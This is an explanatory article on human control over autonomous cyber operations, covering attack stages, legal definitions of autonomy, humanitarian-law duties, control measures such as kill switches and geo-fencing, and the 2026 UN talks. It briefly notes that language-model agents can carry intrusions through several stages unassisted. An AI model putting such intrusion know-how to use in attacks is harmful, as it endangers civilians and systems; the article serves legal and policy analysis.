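# Human control over autonomous cyber operations

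## Cyber operations, autonomy and the law of attack

Human control over autonomous cyber operations is the influence people keep over software that enters computer networks and acts there without anyone directing its steps. A cyber operation uses software to enter, disrupt, alter or destroy computer systems or data. Spies, criminals and armed forces carry out such operations, usually with people directing the software as it runs. But a person can also launch a program that finds its target and acts on it without further direction. Australia is already investing in military versions that use artificial intelligence, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*.

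The idea of human control comes from the debate about physical weapons that select and strike a target after someone has switched them on. Diplomats have discussed these weapons separately from cyber operations. Vignard, in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, compared the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014, with the UN expert groups on cyber security, the first of which met in 2004. Hardly anyone took part in both. "Meaningful human control", advocacy groups' term for sufficient human control, became a major topic in the weapons talks but never came up in the cyber groups. The United States Department of Defense also left cyber systems out of its 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. People familiar with the drafting described this as a matter of convenience, because the directive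 was urgent and including cyber would have delayed it.

### The stages of a cyber operation

An operation against a defended network rarely achieves its effect in one step. Security analysts call the sequence of stages a "kill chain", and most versions begin with reconnaissance, in which the attackers learn what machines and software the target organisation runs, how these connect and who works with them. The next stage is access, in which the attackers enter a first machine. They may use an exploit (code or a technique that takes advantage of a software flaw), a stolen password or an update from a supplier the target trusts.

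Attackers seldom enter through the machine they ultimately want to affect. They may start with an office computer when their target is a pump controller three networks away, so they move from machine to machine, collecting access rights and mapping the networks as they go. Along the way they install an implant, software that lets them return later. They may wait months after the first entry to release the payload, the part of the tool that produces the intended effect. That effect starts in a computer but often extends beyond it, for example by stopping a turbine or preventing a hospital from opening its records.

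Espionage and sabotage share most of this sequence. Gisel and Olejnik's *The Potential Human Cost of Cyber Operations* reports on a meeting of technical experts that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held in November 2018. It distinguishes "access operations", which collect information, from "effects operations", which disable or damage something. Their early steps may be identical, and an attacker can turn one into the other fairly simply by loading a different payload. The defender often cannot tell which it is facing until the effect occurs, and may assume the worst and overreact. The experts drew mostly on peacetime cases because armed forces disclose little about what they do in war, so their account is better evidence of what is technically possible than of what armed forces do.

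The sequence matters for human control because people are much more involved in some stages than in others. A team can spend months on reconnaissance and access. The payload may run in less than a second, on a machine that no one on the team can reach at that moment.

### What makes a cyber capability autonomous

In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, a volume from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn (the CCDCOE), Liivoja and Väljataga (2021) use the definition of autonomy from their 2019 working paper with Maarja Naagel. Under that definition, a system operates autonomously if it can perform some task without real-time interaction with a human operator. Autonomy is therefore a matter of degree and applies to particular functions. For example, a tool might spread through a network by itself but wait for a command before releasing its payload.

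Another, narrower definition in the legal literature covers software agents that someone has programmed to carry out specific tasks through cyberspace without real-time human control or oversight. Unlike the 2019 definition, it excludes a tool that needs no help but has an operator watching it, ready to intervene. The narrower definition is more useful for questions of control because it identifies the cases in which nobody is in a position to step in.

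Neither definition requires artificial intelligence. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, satisfies both because its makers, who could not count on an internet connection inside the plant, put all of its logic into the code. The 2019 definition even covers an ordinary firewall, which lets traffic into a network or blocks it. Tim McFarland accepts this in his chapter on the concept of autonomy in Liivoja and Väljataga's volume, and remarks that regulators do not worry about such static devices.

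McFarland's account of how the software works is a good guide to the differences that matter. The simplest kind follows fixed rules of the form "if X happens, do A, otherwise do B". A cyber weapon of this kind might carry a description of one type of military database. If it finds a system that fits the description, it damages that system; otherwise it keeps searching. The developers chose the targets when they wrote the description, even though the program appears to choose them.

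Adaptive software adjusts its own lower-level rules when conditions change, within a model that its designers built beforehand. When the environment is too complicated to model, designers use machine learning. They give the software examples of situations with the desired responses, and it derives a general rule. Some systems keep learning after release, so they may be following a rule that no person has seen.

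Other software plans its own steps. In 2016 the American defence research agency DARPA held its Cyber Grand Challenge, where programs had to find and repair flaws in their own software while attacking flaws in their rivals' software. They had to decide without human help which flaws to patch, which teams to attack and which exploits to use. An agent built on a language model, the technology behind chatbots, receives a goal in ordinary language and a set of tools. It generates a step, runs it, takes in the result and generates the next. In 2026 such agents can carry an intrusion through several stages with no person choosing the steps, and some attackers are already trying them in real operations. Systems that keep up a campaign against a well-defended network for weeks or months without oversight are still a forecast.

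McFarland argues that none of this removes human control. He writes that autonomy is control "applied in a different way, in advance rather than in real time", and that even a learning program is carrying out what its operator intended. This is convincing for software that follows fixed rules, but much less convincing for software that learns and plans, because an intention can be clear while the steps toward it are not. McFarland also says that people tend to use the word "autonomous" where nobody could reasonably foresee the exact sequence of steps. Someone who asks an agent to "disable the air defence network" has fixed the purpose, but may learn only afterwards which machines the agent passed through and what it did to them.

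### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to cyber operations as it does to bombing. Liivoja and Väljataga note that states have confirmed this without reservation. The law's main text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its rules on attack rest on three principles.

Distinction means that the parties may direct their operations only against military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Everything else is civilian. A dual-use system, one that serves civilian and military users, can meet the test, though perhaps only in part. The ICRC's 2019 report *International Humanitarian Law and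 the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts* gives the example of a power grid of which one section has become a military objective. An attacker may strike only that section. The Protocol also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that the attacker cannot aim at a specific objective or whose effects the attacker cannot limit.

The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker has to forecast both the harm and the advantage, which have no common unit. A commander whose forecast was reasonable has not broken the rule merely because the harm turned out worse than expected.

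Precautions are the practical duties, most of which stand in Article 57. Those who plan or decide on an attack must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
- choose means and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least keep it to a minimum;
- refrain from launching an attack that they expect to be disproportionate.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military considerations. When several objectives offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least. The attacker must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it.

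Article 57 also covers attacks that have already begun. The attacker has to call off or pause such an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is civilian or specially protected, or that civilians would suffer excessive harm. A pilot who sees a school bus on the bridge can turn away. When software carries out the attack, such a problem becomes apparent only if a person or the program itself is checking for it, and discovering it helps only if there is a way to stop the attack.

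All these duties fall on people. The ICRC insists that humans, not machines, must comply with the law, so commanders must keep enough control to make judgements that fit the situation. Liivoja and Väljataga start from the same point but demand less. They think the question is whether people can obey the law while using an autonomous system, not whether the system itself can obey it. If the system can make a legally required assessment, they think an operator may let it do so. If it cannot, somebody has to decide beforehand, intervene during the operation, restrict the environment in which the software runs, or combine these. Eric Talbot Jensen, an American law professor who also contributed to their volume, holds that the duty to take precautions does not require constant human judgement. The disagreement is largely about whether weighing civilian lives against military advantage is a calculation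 that software could one day perform or a judgement that a person has to make.

### Which cyber operations count as attacks

The NATO CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions* sets out two levels of duty. The duty to take constant care to spare civilians applies to every military operation. More specific duties, such as those to verify targets and to call off the operation, apply only to attacks. Which duties the people behind a cyber operation have therefore depends on whether it is an attack, and lawyers disagree about that.

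The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Almost everyone accepts that an operation can be violent because of its consequences, so malicious code that makes a boiler explode is an attack. An operation that breaks nothing is harder to classify. Suppose an army shuts down the software that runs a city's payment system. Nobody can buy food by card for a week, and then every machine works again.

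Under the narrow reading, this is not an attack, because it caused no physical damage or injury. Israel took roughly this position in 2020. Defenders of this reading can point to the ordinary meaning of "violence" and to the many disruptive wartime acts, such as jamming a radio signal or spreading propaganda, that nobody calls attacks. They can add that a low threshold for what counts as an attack might push commanders to use a bomb instead of a reversible cyber operation, at least where the target is military and either method would be lawful.

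The ICRC takes the wider view that operations impairing the function of civilian infrastructure should fall under the rules on attack, since otherwise those rules do not fully protect civilian objects. It has put its position on cyber operations to two UN groups, as its lawyers recount in *Twenty years on* (2022). The Protocol gives the wider view some support, because its definition of a military objective mentions "neutralization" alongside destruction and capture, which suggests that the drafters had more than physical damage in mind. France said in 2019 that even a temporary loss of service can amount to an attack. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential restatement of the law from 2017, reports that its experts disagreed, with most counting loss of function as damage if the repair requires new physical parts.

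That compromise is hard to defend from the standpoint of someone who cannot buy food, because it makes no difference to them whether technicians replace a circuit board or reinstall a program. The wider view better serves the law's purpose, but it needs a lower limit, or merely slowing a website would count as an attack. The law remains unsettled. In her foreword to Gisel and Olejnik's report, Cordula Droege, the ICRC's chief legal officer, wrote that there was too little consensus to give civilians clear legal protection. It is also unsettled whether data is an object that the law protects.

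Most known cyber operations disrupt systems or steal from them and destroy nothing physical. If an operation is an attack only when it causes physical damage, a commander could release an autonomous tool against the payment system under no duty more specific than constant care, apart from the law's special protection for things such as hospitals and drinking water. A requirement of human control based on the rules of attack would then not cover most of what autonomous software is likely to do.

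### Copies, shared networks, distance and speed

Ideas about control that people worked out for physical weapons depend on facts about physical weapons. Four facts about software and networks upset them.

A program can be copied and run on ten thousand machines as easily as on one, whereas an army has a limited number of missiles and each is destroyed when it hits. The program may also remain on the target, where others can study it. The ICRC warns that once a cyber tool has been used, stolen or leaked, outsiders may be able to find it, reverse-engineer it and repurpose it.

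Armed forces send data through commercial cables and data centres and use much of the same software as banks and clinics, so few parts of cyberspace are free of civilian systems. Even so, a cyber operation need not be indiscriminate. The experts in Gisel and Olejnik's report judged the global digital infrastructure fairly resilient to widespread effects and found that many of the operations they examined were precise in the technical sense. Tools that spread by themselves usually do so because their designers built them to. The experts did, however, single out health care as particularly vulnerable.

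Distance hardly matters in cyber operations. Gisel and Olejnik observe that an attacker who gets past the defences can reach any point on a network from anywhere in the world. A limit in kilometres can keep a loitering drone within one valley, but it does not confine a program. A program's ability to reach another computer depends on whether a path connects them and how that path is guarded.

Individual actions in a cyber operation take milliseconds. Vignard wrote in 2017 that automated responses to network threats were already too fast for people to observe or control in real time, and Liivoja and Väljataga doubt that anyone would build an autonomous system for its speed and then have an operator second-guess its every step. The operation as a whole can be much slower. A team that has spent four months inside a network has had time to ask what else the target machine is connected to, but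 it may have no time to ask once the payload runs.

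## The elements of human control and what each is for

A team that cannot intervene while a payload runs has to control it in some other way. The debate about physical weapons has produced several lists of control measures, drawn up with drones, mines and missiles in mind. Judging whether a measure can also work for software requires knowing what it is for and which fact about physical weapons makes it effective.

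### The published lists

Article 36, a British organisation that takes its name from the Protocol's article on reviewing new weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". In April 2016 its managing partner, Richard Moyes, gave the experts at the UN talks a paper with four key elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for users about what the attack should achieve, how the technology works and where they are using it;
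- human judgement and action in good time, with a chance to intervene before it is too late;
- accountability to a certain standard.

Moyes began with two premises: that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. "Meaningful" marks a threshold above that level of involvement, which he left for states to define.

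The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC later produced a more practical list together. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sorted the measures by what the user controls:

- the weapon's parameters of use, meaning the type of target and task, the time and area of operation, the weapon's effects, and its deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms;
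- the environment, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by keeping them out while it operates;
- human–machine interaction, meaning the user's ability to supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary.

In October 2025 the ICRC proposed such measures for a treaty in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain, and those that target people directly. All others should attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The ICRC would also limit how long and over what area they operate, and how many times they may strike. A person should be able to supervise them, intervene and switch them off. Where that is not feasible, the weapons must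 be able to destroy or neutralise themselves.

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civil society groups, holds much the same position. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and restrictions on the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

### What the controls compensate for

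A soldier with a rifle chooses whom to shoot and when. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon chooses a description, and the weapon strikes when its sensors pick up something that fits. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, when or where. Boulanin and colleagues see three legal difficulties in this:

- The law asks for judgements about value, such as whether civilian harm would be excessive, while the weapon works from measurements.
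- The facts may change after activation, as when enemy troops leave a house and it becomes civilian again.
- People can limit a weapon's effects only if they can foresee them.

The ICRC concludes that, before activation, the commander has to assess every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, whatever triggers it. Nobody can do that for an unlimited number of possibilities, so the controls reduce the number. For example, the commander of a radar-hunting drone has only a few cases to think through if it flies for twenty minutes over empty desert, but more than anyone could consider if it roams a province for a week.

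Armed forces already used such controls before anyone listed them. Air-defence crews restrict their systems to incoming missiles and similar targets, warn civilian aircraft by radio to stay away, and watch the systems while they run. Boulanin and colleagues found no single combination of controls that suits every situation, but they did find that a strict control can make up for a weak one. For instance, if the enemy may jam the radio link, the user cannot count on supervision and has to narrow the targets or add a fail-safe. For the same reason, it makes sense to look for substitutes in cyberspace, where some of the usual controls do not work.

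People disagree about whether software could ever make legal judgements, but both sides accept all three types of control as a minimum. The case for the controls therefore does not depend on resolving that dispute.

It fits software only in part, though. Cyber operators often know exactly which machine they want to affect, but they may not know what route the tool will take, when it will arrive or what else depends on that machine. The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it navigates by itself to a target that someone has already chosen. This is reasonable for a missile, which can fly over a village without touching it. But software travels by entering other computers, so even a tool with a single fixed target can do unforeseen things to machines along the way.

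### Predictability and understanding

Predictability lets people foresee a weapon's effects well enough to limit them. Using a weapon without that knowledge amounts to what the ICRC calls "blind firing". Article 36 adds reliability, which includes failing without causing harm, and transparency, which means that practical users can understand how the technology works. They need to know what the weapon will treat as a target and what will happen when it strikes, but not every technical detail.

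Moyes points out that predictability depends on the surroundings as much as on the machine. Even a weapon that follows fixed rules can surprise its user if something unexpected matches its target description. Armed forces deal with this by testing, which is informative because physical effects are fairly regular. The same charge produces roughly the same blast on a test range and on a battlefield, and the blast weakens with distance. Predictability in this sense depends on a weapon's effects following from its construction and on the test site resembling the place where the weapon is used.

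The information that Article 36 wants users to have serves the same purpose. To make a prediction, a commander has to know what the attack is meant to achieve, how the weapon works and what surrounds the target. For a physical attack, much of this context is visible from outside. For example, a reconnaissance aircraft can photograph the houses beside a depot.

### Limits on target, area, time and number

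Limits on the type of target are meant to keep the commander's legal judgement valid until the strike. A warship that is a military objective at noon will almost certainly still be one at three o'clock, but a truck carrying soldiers at noon may be carrying refugees by then. The limit works because things built for war usually differ physically from civilian things and cannot quickly be converted to another use. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that responds to the sonar signature of a military submarine and that a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger. People are much harder to classify because a soldier can surrender or be wounded within seconds, which is one reason the ICRC wants to ban autonomous attacks on them.

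Limits on area and time keep the weapon within the situation the commander has examined. Article 36 argues that, in environments of equal complexity, a larger area or a longer operation always means less control. People and objects come and go, and the commander's intentions may change. A large stretch of sea may still be easier to understand than a small part of a town.

An area limit relies on a weapon having limited reach and on its effects fading beyond the point of impact. A time limit relies on people and vehicles moving slowly enough that a valley shown empty in a reconnaissance picture will probably still be empty ten minutes later.

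A limit on the number of strikes caps the total harm and makes a person decide again before the weapon does more. Physical weapons have such a limit even if nobody sets one, because they run out of ammunition. Treaties have also counted munitions for this purpose. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts a weapon from its ban only if, among other conditions, it contains fewer than ten submunitions that each engage a single target.

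### Control over the surroundings

Keeping civilians out of the area protects them even when the weapon makes a mistake. This control depends on people being able to see who is in the area and keep others out. At sea and in the air, armed forces can declare exclusion zones and warn ships and aircraft by radio. On land, they put up fences and signs.

Controlling a weapon's surroundings has a poor record on land. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that fences and warning signs around minefields failed to reduce the danger to civilians, and in 1997 states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines altogether. Such controls were unreliable even for a field that someone could walk around, which is a reason for caution about any equivalent in a network that civilians and soldiers share.

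### Supervision, intervention and self-destruction

Supervision lets people notice when their assumptions have failed, and the ability to intervene lets them respond, as Article 57 requires. This is physically possible because a person can observe the weapon or its target, a signal can reach the weapon, and the person has enough time to react before the strike.

People are poor supervisors even when all these conditions are met. Boulanin and colleagues describe operators who trust a reliable machine so much that they stop checking it, and others who ignore a machine that has raised too many false alarms. An operator who has had nothing to do may also fail to grasp a sudden emergency in time. A commander of the American Patriot air-defence system described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". This problem contributed to two incidents in 2003 in which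 the Patriot system fired on friendly forces.

Supervision also takes a lot of people. The robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, whom Boulanin and colleagues cite, proposed a formula for the number needed:

N_h = N_v + N_p + 1

Here N_h is the number of people, N_v the number of vehicles and N_p the number of payloads on them. The extra person is a safety officer, so one drone with one payload needs three people. For a program running on ten thousand computers, with each copy counted as a vehicle with one payload, the formula would give 20,001 people. The formula was not designed for that case, but the result shows how much human supervision depends on there being few weapons.

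Self-destruction is the fallback when nobody can reach the weapon. A 1907 convention already required certain naval mines to become harmless once their users had lost control of them. Self-destruction ends the danger from a mine because the mine is a single object, so nothing remains that could explode later.

### Accountability

Accountability means someone has to answer for the result, which gives people a reason to be careful and lets others examine their decisions afterwards. Article 36 would begin an investigation with the person who activated the weapon, though the fault may lie with the manufacturer or whoever supplied the information. This assumes that investigators can trace the damage to that person. A missile leaves a crater and fragments and comes from a launcher that belonged to someone, but a cyber intrusion may leave no comparable trail, or a false one.

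### The United Nations text of 2026

Diplomats have worked on these elements in the Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", under which the control required varies with the situation. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) recounts that delegates were still debating what the phrase meant in September 2025.

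The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (draft of December 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons combined with other technology that together can find, choose and attack a target without human intervention. The description does not expressly require a physical weapon. Whether it covers malicious software would depend on whether the software counts as a weapon and on what the word "lethal" adds to the description. The draft also provides for limits on types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements.

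On 5 September 2026 the convention's member states adopted a final report by consensus. The report is not binding, and the United States had sought flexibility on human judgement, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states affirmed that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and kept restrictions on systems that cannot comply. They removed the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and with them most of Article 36's first element. They also dropped design and development, cut a mention of ethical considerations and confined the text to international humanitarian law.

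Two of these cuts would matter a lot if anyone applied the text to software. Programmers have to write most limits on a cyber tool into its code before release, so rules that ignore design would not cover those limits. Humanitarian law governs armed conflict, but most known cyber operations take place outside armed conflict.

In November 2026 the convention's Review Conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

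### The case for extending the elements to cyber operations

The people who developed the elements did not test them on software. The SIPRI and ICRC workshop behind the 2020 report used scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. A field manual that the UN's disarmament research institute presented to delegates in March 2026 also uses such scenarios, according to UNODA, the UN disarmament office. The ICRC defines autonomous weapons by sensors that measure things like heat, movement and sound, and a program inside a network does not use such sensors.

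Yet the ICRC describes similar limits in its separate work on cyber operations. "System-fencing" prevents malicious software from running unless the computer precisely matches the intended target. "Geo-fencing" confines it to a certain range of internet addresses. A "kill switch" disables it after a set time or on a signal from outside. These measures correspond closely to limits on target, area and duration, and to the power to deactivate. The ICRC presents them as precautions that spare civilians rather than as human control, but they serve the same purpose of keeping a tool's effects within what its users foresaw and intended.

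Among legal scholars, Marta Stroppa argues in *Legal and Ethical Implications of Autonomous Cyber Capabilities* (2023) for retaining human control in cyberspace, and Perez argues that the elements of human control extend to cyber capabilities. The legal part of their case is strong because the ban on indiscriminate attacks requires an attacker to foresee and limit the effects of a program as much as those of a drone.

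### Objections

Much of the moral unease about autonomous weapons concerns machines that kill people, which cyber operations rarely do. Boulanin and colleagues find the worry about human dignity most acute when people are the targets. They suggest that even a strict ethical view might make an exception for uninhabited, purely military targets such as missiles. A program that wipes a radar computer does not decide whether a person lives, and the computer cannot surrender. The ICRC's reasons for banning anti-personnel weapons therefore do not carry over to cyber operations.

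It weakens the other elements less. The rules on attack protect civilian property as well as lives, and unpredictable effects are dangerous whatever the target is. If a tool meant for a military server also disables a hospital's records, patients may suffer even though nobody targeted them.

Another objection is that autonomous cyber capabilities are only tools, which existing law already governs. The legal scholar Samuli Haataja treats them this way. Advocates of human control largely agree with the premise. One of them, Article 36, insists that autonomous weapons are machines and that only people apply the law. The ICRC goes further and says a rigorous legal review under existing rules should already produce many of the limits it wants.

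Haataja's point is a good reason to doubt that cyber tools need a new body of law, but the existing rules leave much unsettled, including which limits a commander should set. Article 36 fears that armed forces will treat ever larger operations as one "attack", so that a single human judgement covers what would once have required many. The temptation is greater with a tool that moves through networks for months. Limits on time, area and number counteract it by fixing when a new judgement is required.

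Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, but it excludes cyber capabilities. Its requirements currently apply to an autonomous drone that bombs a radar station but not to an autonomous program that shuts the same station down. The exclusion is sometimes cited as evidence that cyber operations belong in a separate category. Vignard's sources gave urgency as the reason for it in 2012, but that explains little now, because the department kept the exclusion when it revised the directive in January 2023. The department may prefer to handle cyber operations through their own approval procedures, but that would not show that the operations need less control.

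## When in a cyber operation human control should be judged

An approval procedure requires human judgement at one moment, usually well before anyone uses the tool. The timing matters less for an air strike, because the order, the release and the explosion often happen within a few hours. But developers may finish a cyber tool a year before it damages anything, and operators may leave it inside a network for months before they activate it. People make decisions at each of these points. If a government may choose which point to judge, it can claim that almost any operation is under human control.

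### Seven moments of decision

| Moment | What people can know | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The tool's purpose and the kind of system it should affect, but often not the particular network or the date | Almost everything, including how the tool recognises its target and whether it can receive commands |
| Legal approval | Test results and the intended use | They can refuse, demand changes or attach conditions |
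| Gaining access | What reconnaissance has shown from outside | The way in, and whether to enter at all |
| Placing the implant | The machine, its users and its connections on that day | The settings and the trigger; they can also withdraw |
| Activation | Whatever they have learned about the target up to then | The target, timing and effect, within the options the developers built in |
| The software's choice of each machine | What the software reports, if a link exists | Very little, unless the software waits for an answer |
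| Release of the payload | The state of the target, if the software asks first; otherwise nothing until the effect shows | They can refuse, if the software asks |

The order of activation and access can vary. Operators have to activate an agent first if it is to gain access on its own. An implant with its own trigger is active from the day they place it.

People have the most power over a tool during development, when they know the least about where it will end up. Developers can rewrite any part of it but may never have heard of the network where it will be used. By the time operators activate the tool, they may have watched that network for months, but they can no longer add functions to the tool.

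In 2018 the UN expert group divided a weapon's life into phases, which Boulanin and colleagues list as study, development, acquisition, deployment, use and an assessment afterwards. Deployment covers training and mission planning, and use begins with activation. Gaining access and placing an implant have no phase of their own, presumably because a missile is not placed inside its target months before someone decides whether to fire it.

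### Programming as human control

In 2018 the ICRC's law and policy blog published a post arguing that "autonomous control is human control", with a disclaimer that posts do not represent the organisation's position. The argument resembles McFarland's about cyber capabilities:

1. A weapon's control system is a computer running software that people wrote.
2. Unless it malfunctions, that software determines whether and when the weapon attacks. This is true even of a system that learns, because people wrote the process by which it learns.
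3. A computer is an object and cannot take a decision away from anyone.
4. The choice is therefore between a decision that a person makes live and a decision process that a person laid down earlier.
5. Control is meaningful if human and technical measures together ensure that the operation follows the commander's intent and the law, whether or not anyone is supervising.

It is hard to dispute that people wrote the software or that a computer is an object. As in McFarland's version, the argument is weakest for learning systems. One reader commented that programmers could hardly anticipate what a machine would learn. The reply was that developers would have to constrain and test the learning beforehand, but it left open whether lawyers should review each new behaviour or only the learning process. Another reader doubted that a programmer's choice of software design amounts to judging that a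 particular object is a military objective.

The post also sets a higher standard than its slogan suggests. A tool that people wrote in January still carries out their instructions in June, but those instructions may no longer suit the target. If civilians have begun to depend on the target and the software can't detect this, the operation may no longer follow the law or the commander's intent. Someone then has to check, and the post acknowledges that some operations need a great deal of direct human involvement.

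### Control over the whole life of a weapon

The United Kingdom and Australia would judge human control across the whole process of making and using a weapon. The British paper, *Human Machine Touchpoints*, covered control over weapon development and the targeting cycle, the routine armed forces follow to choose and strike targets. Reaching Critical Will lists it among the August 2018 papers for the UN talks. Australia submitted a paper on its "system of control" in March 2019. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) describes nine stages, which run from strategic priorities through testing and legal review.

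Many people's decisions affect what a weapon does, and some of those decisions, such as what the weapon can recognise, can only be made early on. No single person makes them all, so looking only at the operator gives a false picture. Merel Ekelhof similarly complained on the ICRC's blog, in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), that discussions of human control typically concentrate on the operator and the weapon during use. In 2024 the UK government said human judgement would always be necessary throughout the development and use of autonomous weapons.

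This approach suits software well. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that the lawyers who review an autonomous weapon must take part in its design, programming and training. They must consider how much people contribute to targeting decisions, what standard the machine has to meet and how to keep it within the law after release. Traditional reviews do not normally cover these matters. A lawyer who sees a cyber tool only once it is finished can reject it, but it may be too late to add a way of sending it commands.

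The danger is that early decisions replace later ones. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) criticise the Dutch "wider loop" approach, under which commanders exercise control when they plan an operation, as overly permissive. Article 36, in its *Letter to the UK government*, worried that the British view might put too much weight on early research and development. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the US government said that it had deliberately decided to permit weapons programmed to make "decisions" about targeting, and that the machine need not assess for itself whether a target is a military objective. In that case a person has to make the assessment at some particular time.

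In September 2026, shortly before states adopted the final report in Geneva, Türkiye's delegate said the references to control and human judgement should not be read as "requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. Türkiye also understood the text to permit autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a person had authorised earlier. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, insisted that the text created no new legal obligations.

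Few participants in the debate demand constant direct control, so that part of Türkiye's statement is modest. The part about navigation matters more for software, because software may have to break into uninvolved companies' computers to reach a target. Türkiye also did not say how old an authorisation may be.

### The case for control at the point of use

The ICRC starts from the problem that the facts can change between a weapon's programming and its activation, and again before it strikes. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that human involvement in earlier stages cannot substitute for control measures at the point of use.

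They accept that the earlier stages matter but reject the tendency to treat all stages as equally important. In their approach, states first work out what a user has to be able to do during a specific attack, then design, test and review the weapon accordingly. Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, writes in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that autonomous systems may therefore have to work at human speed so that people can exercise control during use.

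That would rule out many cyber tools if it applied to every step. Nobody can slow down or check on software inside a network with no outside connection. At the UN talks in April 2018, the researcher Anja Dahlmann described the physical equivalent as "boxed autonomy". According to Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS*, this means that people gather all the information and set all the safeguards in advance, and the machine follows predefined failure modes if it detects a problem. The ICRC's position leaves some room for this because a user can exercise control at activation by setting strict limits.

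The two camps are therefore closer than they sound, since both accept that design matters and neither wants a person to steer every movement. They disagree about whether a careful early decision removes the need for another at the time of the operation. The ICRC has the better legal argument, because approving a weapon months earlier cannot establish that its target is a military objective on the day it is used.

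### When an attack starts and ends

Requiring people to control "the specific attack" settles little unless it is clear when the attack begins. Boulanin and colleagues hold that it begins when the weapon is activated, because from then on the weapon directly endangers anything in its area that fits its target profile, even if its sensors have not yet detected it. They reject another interpretation, that the attack begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. They support their view with a comparison to mines. In a 1982 survey by the International Society of Military Law and the Law of War, members generally felt that a mine constitutes an attack whenever it directly endangers someone, even if nobody has stepped on it.

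When an attack is taken to begin determines whether a person is present when the legal duties apply. If it begins when the software selects a machine, the only people involved may have finished their work weeks earlier. If it begins at activation, someone has just given an order and can be expected to know the facts. But a single activation may then cover several hundred machines, and Article 36 fears that the idea of one "attack" will be stretched in this way.

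Deciding when an attack ends raises a similar problem. Boulanin and colleagues treat the use phase as lasting until the attack is completed, aborted or terminated. Suppose a payload disables a server for a day and the implant stays behind. If the attack is over, a commander who later wants to disable the server again needs a new judgement based on the facts at that time. If the attack is still going on, one decision might cover years of repeated damage.

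The comparison with mines also shows why implants are difficult to judge. An implant that waits for a command is like a mine without a fuse. It endangers nobody directly until someone activates it, so on Boulanin and colleagues' view the attack has not begun. An implant with its own trigger, such as a date or an event on the network, is more like a mine that is ready to explode, and the attack starts when operators put it in place. The code may be nearly identical in both cases, but the commander makes the legal judgement about the waiting implant months later, while the operators of the self-triggering one have to judge everything that might happen afterwards when they install it.

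### The Volt Typhoon intrusions

CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise US Critical Infrastructure* (February 2024), a joint advisory from the US cyber security agency and its partners, reported signs that Volt Typhoon, a group of intruders whom US agencies link to the Chinese state, had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. In TSA's *US and International Partners Publish Cybersecurity Advisory* (2024), officials said that Chinese activity had shifted from espionage towards preparing for possible disruptive attacks on critical infrastructure. The agencies were highly confident that the intruders wanted to move from ordinary computer networks to the equipment that runs physical processes. According to TechTarget's *CISA*, a news article on the advisory, the agencies had found that the activity did not fit espionage. They inferred the group's purpose from the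 access and preparation they observed.

The case illustrates a long wait rather than autonomy, since people appear to direct the group's work. The group relies on valid accounts and on tools already present on the victims' machines, so it may not need a special implant to return.

Over five years a company can replace its equipment, connect new customers and change what its computers do, but an attacker can keep its knowledge of the network current. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's version of the advisory, *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, reports that the group keeps devoting resources to understanding the target environment after the initial break-in. A team that does this may know a network better in its fifth year than in its first week, while operators who leave an implant alone do not gain this knowledge.

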